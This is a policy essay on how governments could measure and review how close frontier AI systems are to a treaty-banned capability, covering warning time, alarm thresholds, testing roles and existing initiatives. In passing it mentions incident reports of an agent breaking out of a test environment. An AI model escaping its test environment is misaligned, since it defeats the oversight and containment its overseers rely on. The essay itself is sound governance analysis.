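Outsiders usually start counting warning time when a company releases a model, but the company may have been using it for weeks by then, or may never release it. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) also describes it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

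In METR's assessment, Model 4 scored 178.6, which is 4.1 points above Opus 5.5, the best public model in 新智元's account. At the recent pace of about 29 points a year, that lead equals about seven weeks of progress. dprkay calculates that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 were about three weeks ahead of public models of the same date. A reviewer who sees only public models should therefore subtract roughly one to two months from the warning, which would reduce the seven months in the first table to between five and six.

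Dating models by internal use would remove some of this error. Brinsa points out that METR's assessment dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. This puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. However, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it could not have discovered an ability that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

After a closed model reaches the prohibited capability, there is a further delay before other developers produce an open-weight model with the same ability, which people can use without the original company's safeguards. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), puts this delay at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Defenders can use the time to repair vulnerable software, often with the help of the closed model.

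This interval gives no warning under a ceiling that no AI system may cross, because a closed model has already crossed it when the interval begins. The interval matters more for limits on widespread harm. If three doublings at the 4.7-month pace leave seven months of warning before a closed model crosses the line, an open-weight model would follow about thirteen or fourteen months after the alarm. But governments that learned of the crossing only through a report four months later would have two or three months before the open-weight model arrived. Theft of the closed model's weights could end the interval at once. The cyber figure may also be wrong for biology or automated research, where open-weight developers may lack the same data or computing power.

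### False alarms and missed ones

An alarm that triggers earlier gives more warning but is wrong more often. Suppose a reviewer watches for growth in AECI scores to change from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. After the change, the scores of new models exceed the old trend by about 1.1 points more each month. Suppose scores normally vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a company tests eight models a year.

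| Alarm triggers at | Time for a real acceleration to reach this level | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points above trend | 1.8 months | 75% |
| 4 points above trend | 3.6 months | 17% |

The stricter alarm shortens the warning by less than two months and avoids most of the false alarms. Mythos Preview, 5.8 points above the trend, would have triggered both alarms, and Opus 4.7, about 1 point above it, would have triggered neither. A company that built one unusually large model and then returned to its old pace would also trigger the alarm, so the reviewer would have to look for a cause before concluding that the pace had changed.

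Waiting for certainty is also risky. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post, reports that METR also noted a possible faster rate since 2024, of one doubling every three to five months, but had only six data points to support it. METR's January 2026 update then put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. At that rate, a threshold three doublings away would be reached in about nine months instead of 21, so a cautious reviewer who had dismissed the early sign as noise could have overestimated the time left by about a year.

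How sure a government should be before it acts depends on the cost of each mistake. If a missed alarm would cost M and an unnecessary response F, acting makes sense when the probability of a real crossing is above

F ÷ (F + M)

If a missed alarm would do 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary response, the government should act at a probability of about 5%. The threshold should be far lower for a minor response, such as running 50 more tests, and higher for stopping a company's research, because a false alarm would then do much more harm.

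This calculation treats each alarm as a separate event, but people learn from earlier alarms. Iran's breakout time stayed at about a week for more than three years and Iran did not build a bomb, so the figure no longer distinguished a dangerous month from an ordinary one. An AI alarm that stays on for every new model would have the same problem. A review body could keep the first alarm for routine checks that take little effort and set a second one closer to the prohibited capability for more burdensome measures, but the second would leave less time to act.

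## How states could review progress toward a ceiling

An alarm helps governments only if they have agreed beforehand who will check it and what will happen next. Regular joint reviews could settle both questions. The best-known example is the review system in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change.

### Pledge-and-review

Under the Paris Agreement, each country decides how far to cut its emissions, publishes this pledge and reports on its progress every two years. Every five years, governments hold a global stocktake, in which they compare countries' combined progress with the shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Each country should then make its next pledge more ambitious. The first stocktake took two years and concluded in December 2023 that the world was not on track.

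Diplomats call this method pledge-and-review. A country that misses its pledge faces no penalty. This made it easy for almost every government to join, but it leaves embarrassment as the main pressure on those that fall behind.

An agreed AI ceiling would set one limit for all countries, replacing targets they choose themselves. Each country would report how far its most capable systems were from that limit.

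An AI stocktake would also have to report the shortest distance to the ceiling. Emissions add up, so a deep cut in one country can make up for a rise in another, but a ceiling on AI fails as soon as one system crosses it. If nine countries are 24 months from the ceiling and a tenth is two months away, the average distance is almost 22 months, but governments have only two months to respond.

Reviews would also have to happen far more often than every five years. AISI estimated in February 2026 that AI ability on cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 7,000-fold in five years, compared with a little over half in three months.

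### A quarterly review, step by step

Suppose a treaty forbids any AI system with a time horizon of 40 hours on cyberattacks, at a 50% success rate. The treaty also sets early-warning thresholds at 10 and 20 hours. A quarterly review could run like this:

| Day | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | List every frontier model that staff or customers use | Developers |
| 1–30 | Run the agreed tests and repeat the most important ones | Developers, then national institutes |
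| 31–50 | Retest a random sample of models | International body |
| 51–65 | Put all results on one scale and publish the distances | Technical panel |
| 75 | Meet to decide on any further steps | Governments |

The list has to include unreleased models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The most common reasons were that a release would help competitors and that companies would rather use scarce computing power for their own research. If they are right, a review of only public models would miss the systems closest to the ceiling.

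A developer could also leave a model off the list. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests placing inspectors on site, where they could question employees and examine the hardware. This would make a large training run hard to hide. Extra training of an existing model takes far less computation, so inspectors could miss it more easily.

For each model, the developer would report how close the model is to the ceiling, with a range, along with the test budget, the effort spent and the conditions left untested. It would also report incidents, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment, because they may reveal an ability that the scheduled tests did not cover. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls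 for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

National results are comparable only if institutes try equally hard. To check this, every institute could test the same open-weight model each quarter. Suppose country A's institute measures a time horizon of 6 hours for this reference model and country B's institute measures 4. If B then reports 8 hours for its own best model, the panel could multiply by 1.5 and record 12 hours, which is above the first threshold. The correction assumes that B's institute falls short by the same proportion on both models.

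The panel would judge the distances, and the treaty would fix most of the consequences in advance.

| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| All models are below 10 hours | Quarterly tests continue |
| A model has reached 10 hours | Tests become monthly, examiners move into the developer's offices, and the developer must show that its security is ready |
| A model has reached 20 hours | The developer needs permission for larger training runs or a wider release |
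| The panel cannot rule out 40 hours | The developer stops using the model and secures its weights, and governments meet within a week |

If governments voted on the measurements, they could delay an unwelcome result, as the IAEA's board did when it put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. The treaty could instead reverse the vote, as the Iran deal did, so that the agreed steps begin unless governments vote to stop them.

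Even so, the timing is tight. At 4.7 months per doubling, models go from 10 hours to 40 in 9.4 months. In the worst case, a model reaches 10 hours just after a cut-off date. The next cut-off is three months later, and governments meet 75 days after that. That leaves 3.9 months before models reach 40 hours, which is enough for a response that takes two months.

Getting from 20 hours to 40 takes only 4.7 months. With monthly tests and the same 75 days, governments would have 1.2 months left. The restrictions at 20 hours would therefore have to start when the national institute reports its result, before the panel has checked it.

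Faster reporting would give states more warning. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal for US rules, would have developers file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated AI research and disclose any material change within four business days. If the treaty had a similar rule and developers tested each new model as soon as they began using it, the worst-case warning at 10 hours would rise from 3.9 months to about 6.7 months.

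### Who should run the tests

Developers can test earliest because they have every version of a model before anyone else, but they benefit from a low score. In their September 2026 statement, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect object that companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. They want auditors to choose what to test and be free to publish the results.

National institutes are more independent of the companies and can handle state secrets. They may still be lenient with a company their own government considers a strategic asset, and many countries have no such institute. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its institute, AISI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

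An international body could use the same method in every country, but it would depend on governments for access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Under such an order, the body could not have used foreign inspectors to test those models without an exemption.

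| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness | Most useful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Earliest and fullest access | Gains from a low score | Testing every model |
| National institute | Can handle state secrets | May protect its own country's companies | Repeating key tests and checking the list of models |
| International body | Same method everywhere | Needs governments to grant access | Surprise retests and a common scale |

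Using all three would be slower than relying on one, but each could catch errors that another has a reason to overlook. Examiners could save time by watching the developer's tests as they happen. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another proposal for the United States, points out that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to oversee work in progress.

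### Secrets in the results

Companies will object that reports reveal trade secrets. The objection is reasonable, since details of how a model reached its score could help a rival catch up. Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

A review needs the score and proof of how the examiners obtained it, but much less information about how the developer trained the model. Inspectors could read the sensitive records in the developer's offices, and the panel could publish only a range, such as "between 10 and 20 hours". A range would tell rivals less about the size of any lead than an exact score would.

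Experts at The Future Society's December 2025 session on AI limits, held at the Athens Roundtable conference, strongly supported cryptographic commitments as a further safeguard. A developer would run its test records through a function that turns them into a short code, then publish the code, which doesn't reveal the records' contents. Changing even one character in the records would produce a different code, so an auditor who saw them later could confirm that nobody had altered them. The auditor couldn't tell from the code whether the records were accurate to begin with.

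Test results can also contain dangerous knowledge. The record of a successful cyberattack shows how to repeat it, and a detailed biology result could show which steps a model can help with. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even cooperation on safety between rival countries carries risks.

Where sharing technical details is too risky, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and China discuss broader approaches to testing. An institute could withhold its most dangerous tasks but share its procedure, scores and result for the reference model, though other countries would then have to trust tasks they could not read. For biology, institutes could share harmless stand-in tasks that need the same skills.

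### Weak tests, near-crossings and races

A country that wants its companies to avoid restrictions could test their models half-heartedly. The treaty can reduce this incentive by requiring reviewers to judge each model by the upper end of its estimated range. Each extra run in which the model fails the task lowers that upper end, so a country would gain from testing more.

More runs don't help if the examiners use poor tools, so the review also needs surprise retests. Suppose the international body retests 25% of all models, chosen after countries have submitted their results. If a retest always reveals the true score, a country that understates one model's score every three months has a 68% chance of being caught within a year and a 90% chance within two.

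A country could also stay just short of the line. If its best model were a month from crossing it and other governments needed two months to respond, the country could cross before they acted. The restrictions at 10 and 20 hours discourage this, but they can't erase what the country's engineers have learned, a problem that also weakened the limits on Iran.

Racing is harder to prevent. A report that one country is five months from the ceiling might frighten its rival into speeding up. But governments already form such estimates from intelligence and public test scores, and without inspections they may overestimate their rivals. A ceiling also removes much of the reward for reaching the prohibited capability first, provided each side believes that inspectors would detect a crossing and that other governments would act. Neither condition holds yet. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort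 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports Guterres's September 2026 warning that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses would not solve the problem.

Secret government projects are the largest gap in any such review. The Future Society reports that participants expected governments and companies to cite national security to avoid limits. If a treaty exempted military laboratories, one of them could exceed the ceiling without appearing in any report. Countries could narrow the gap by declaring every large data centre, whatever its purpose, but inspectors would still need to know what each one was running.

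### Disagreement over definitions

Governments may accept a ban on "self-improvement" but disagree about what it covers, since software has helped programmers speed up other software for decades. At the Athens session, participants recommended triggers that would automatically tighten restrictions as capabilities grew, but left the triggers "yet to be defined".

Governments could agree on a test before they agree on a full definition of the danger. In the cyber example, they would only have to accept a list of tasks, how long humans take to complete them, and a 40-hour limit. Participants in Athens thought national institutes could help set such practical thresholds for self-improvement.

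Broad levels may also be easier to negotiate than exact scores. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that, within six months, US agencies publish a common hazard scale modelled on nuclear hazard categories and the safety levels of biological laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Such a scale makes different dangers easier to compare, but two models on the same level may be at very different distances from the next level.

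Any test will need replacing as models improve. If the panel reported results on the old and new tests side by side for two or three rounds, a country could not appear farther from the ceiling just because the test had changed.

### The case for a plain yes-or-no line

Critics of graded limits worry that governments will bargain over the grades. Suppose a country's best model reaches 21 hours and the country asks to raise the 20-hour threshold by a fifth, to 24. This would shorten the warning by only about five weeks, so it seems a small concession. But four increases of a fifth each would raise the threshold to 41 hours, beyond the line itself.

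A plain ban leaves governments less to haggle over. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, bans all use of poison gas in war, so governments don't have to decide how much is too much. Violations of a plain ban are also easier to explain to the public, and a government can respond to them without first defending a doubling time or a confidence interval.

In an interview with Field and colleagues, a researcher who had left a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule can't adapt to circumstances, but it also allows no exceptions, however persuasive the argument for one.

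The 25 participants disagreed about whether such lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. One participant from a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement might require unjustifiable surveillance. Participants also worried that a line set too early could block useful work and that one set too late would have no effect.

Almost all the interviewees favoured greater transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated AI research. Five clearly preferred this to rigid thresholds, often saying so unprompted. One argued that reaching a threshold might turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

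These views support graded reporting, but they don't show opposition to bans, since a person can want both transparency and a red line. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" from developers or governments, which could also describe an early-warning threshold.

The sample is also small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, before most of the progress that has made automated research an immediate concern. One author developed the categories alone, and the team used Claude to classify some of the answers.

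### A fixed ban with graded reports

A treaty could combine a yes-or-no ban with graded reports on how close AI systems are to the prohibited capability. Governments could change the ban only by amending the treaty. The reports would determine how often to test and when precautions begin. Failing to report would itself be a violation, so a country could not avoid restrictions by staying silent.

Combining graded reports with a ban would cover some of the weaknesses of each. Graded reports based on AISI's hardened cyber range would have given no warning, but a ban would still have applied. When models improve more gradually, the reports give governments time to respond that a ban alone does not.

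Governments could still try to weaken the early-warning thresholds. The treaty could limit this by requiring each threshold to be set early enough for the agreed response to be completed before AI systems reach the ceiling. Negotiators could then argue about the pace of progress, which the panel can measure, but they could not simply agree to allow less time than the response takes.

The combination also has a drawback. A minister who reads that the nearest system is 14 months from reaching the ceiling may postpone preparations, even if the range runs from four months to three years. The panel should therefore publish the shortest estimate in the range first.

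### What exists in late 2026

Governments have not yet agreed on a ceiling for AI capabilities, and no intergovernmental body measures how close systems are to one. Several initiatives could supply parts of a review.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to give all countries the same evidence. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that the panel's preliminary report, presented in July, warned that safeguards were failing to keep pace with capabilities. This warning doesn't estimate how much time remains. The separate International AI Safety Report summarises research on capabilities and risks, but it also has no agreed ceiling to measure against.

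In November, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Any measure of how close a system is to a ceiling would depend on common methods, but Guterres has not proposed a unit of measurement or a ceiling. He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will have to see the plan through.

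The most natural place to develop a common scale is the national testing institutes' own network, which began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now goes by the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes have already made a graded measurement together, testing the Chinese model Kimi K3 and counting the steps it completed in a simulated attack. No treaty attaches a consequence to that measurement.

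Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China did not sign.

Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, and that AI serves the public good. None includes a measure of how close an AI system is to a prohibited capability. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December, and these could include such a measure. Chatham House's *How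 the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

AISI has already given the prime minister some graded evidence. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter in which the institute reported that OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Such a figure can rise as AI takes over more research, but it measures the value of the computation used, not the share of the research that AI does.

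China requires AI models to be registered and tested, under a system the Carnegie Endowment describes as flexible and constantly evolving. China's economic planning agency said in November that it would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. The same month, an essay in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These positions leave room for talks on testing, but they don't commit China to reporting how close its systems are to the ceiling or to admitting foreign inspectors.

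The White House and several leading companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in October. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. A voluntary commitment could not require the reports that a treaty would need.

Proposals from outside government go further. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *Radical Optionality* recommends secure channels through which governments could share information about model capabilities. A review would need such channels for results too sensitive to publish.

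CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect want governments to turn the companies' existing limits on recursive self-improvement into a common, independently verified threshold. They want negotiations to start now, and they want more countries to back the September call by more than 27 heads of state and government for AI to remain under human control. The companies' limits differ, so negotiators would have to choose among them or write a new one.

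Participants in Athens considered a new binding treaty unlikely in the near term and preferred to build on existing coalitions and laws. Governments could pursue both routes at once. National institutes could start publishing how far AI systems are from the companies' current thresholds while diplomats negotiate a common threshold. The diplomats would then have several rounds of results to help them choose that threshold and a margin.
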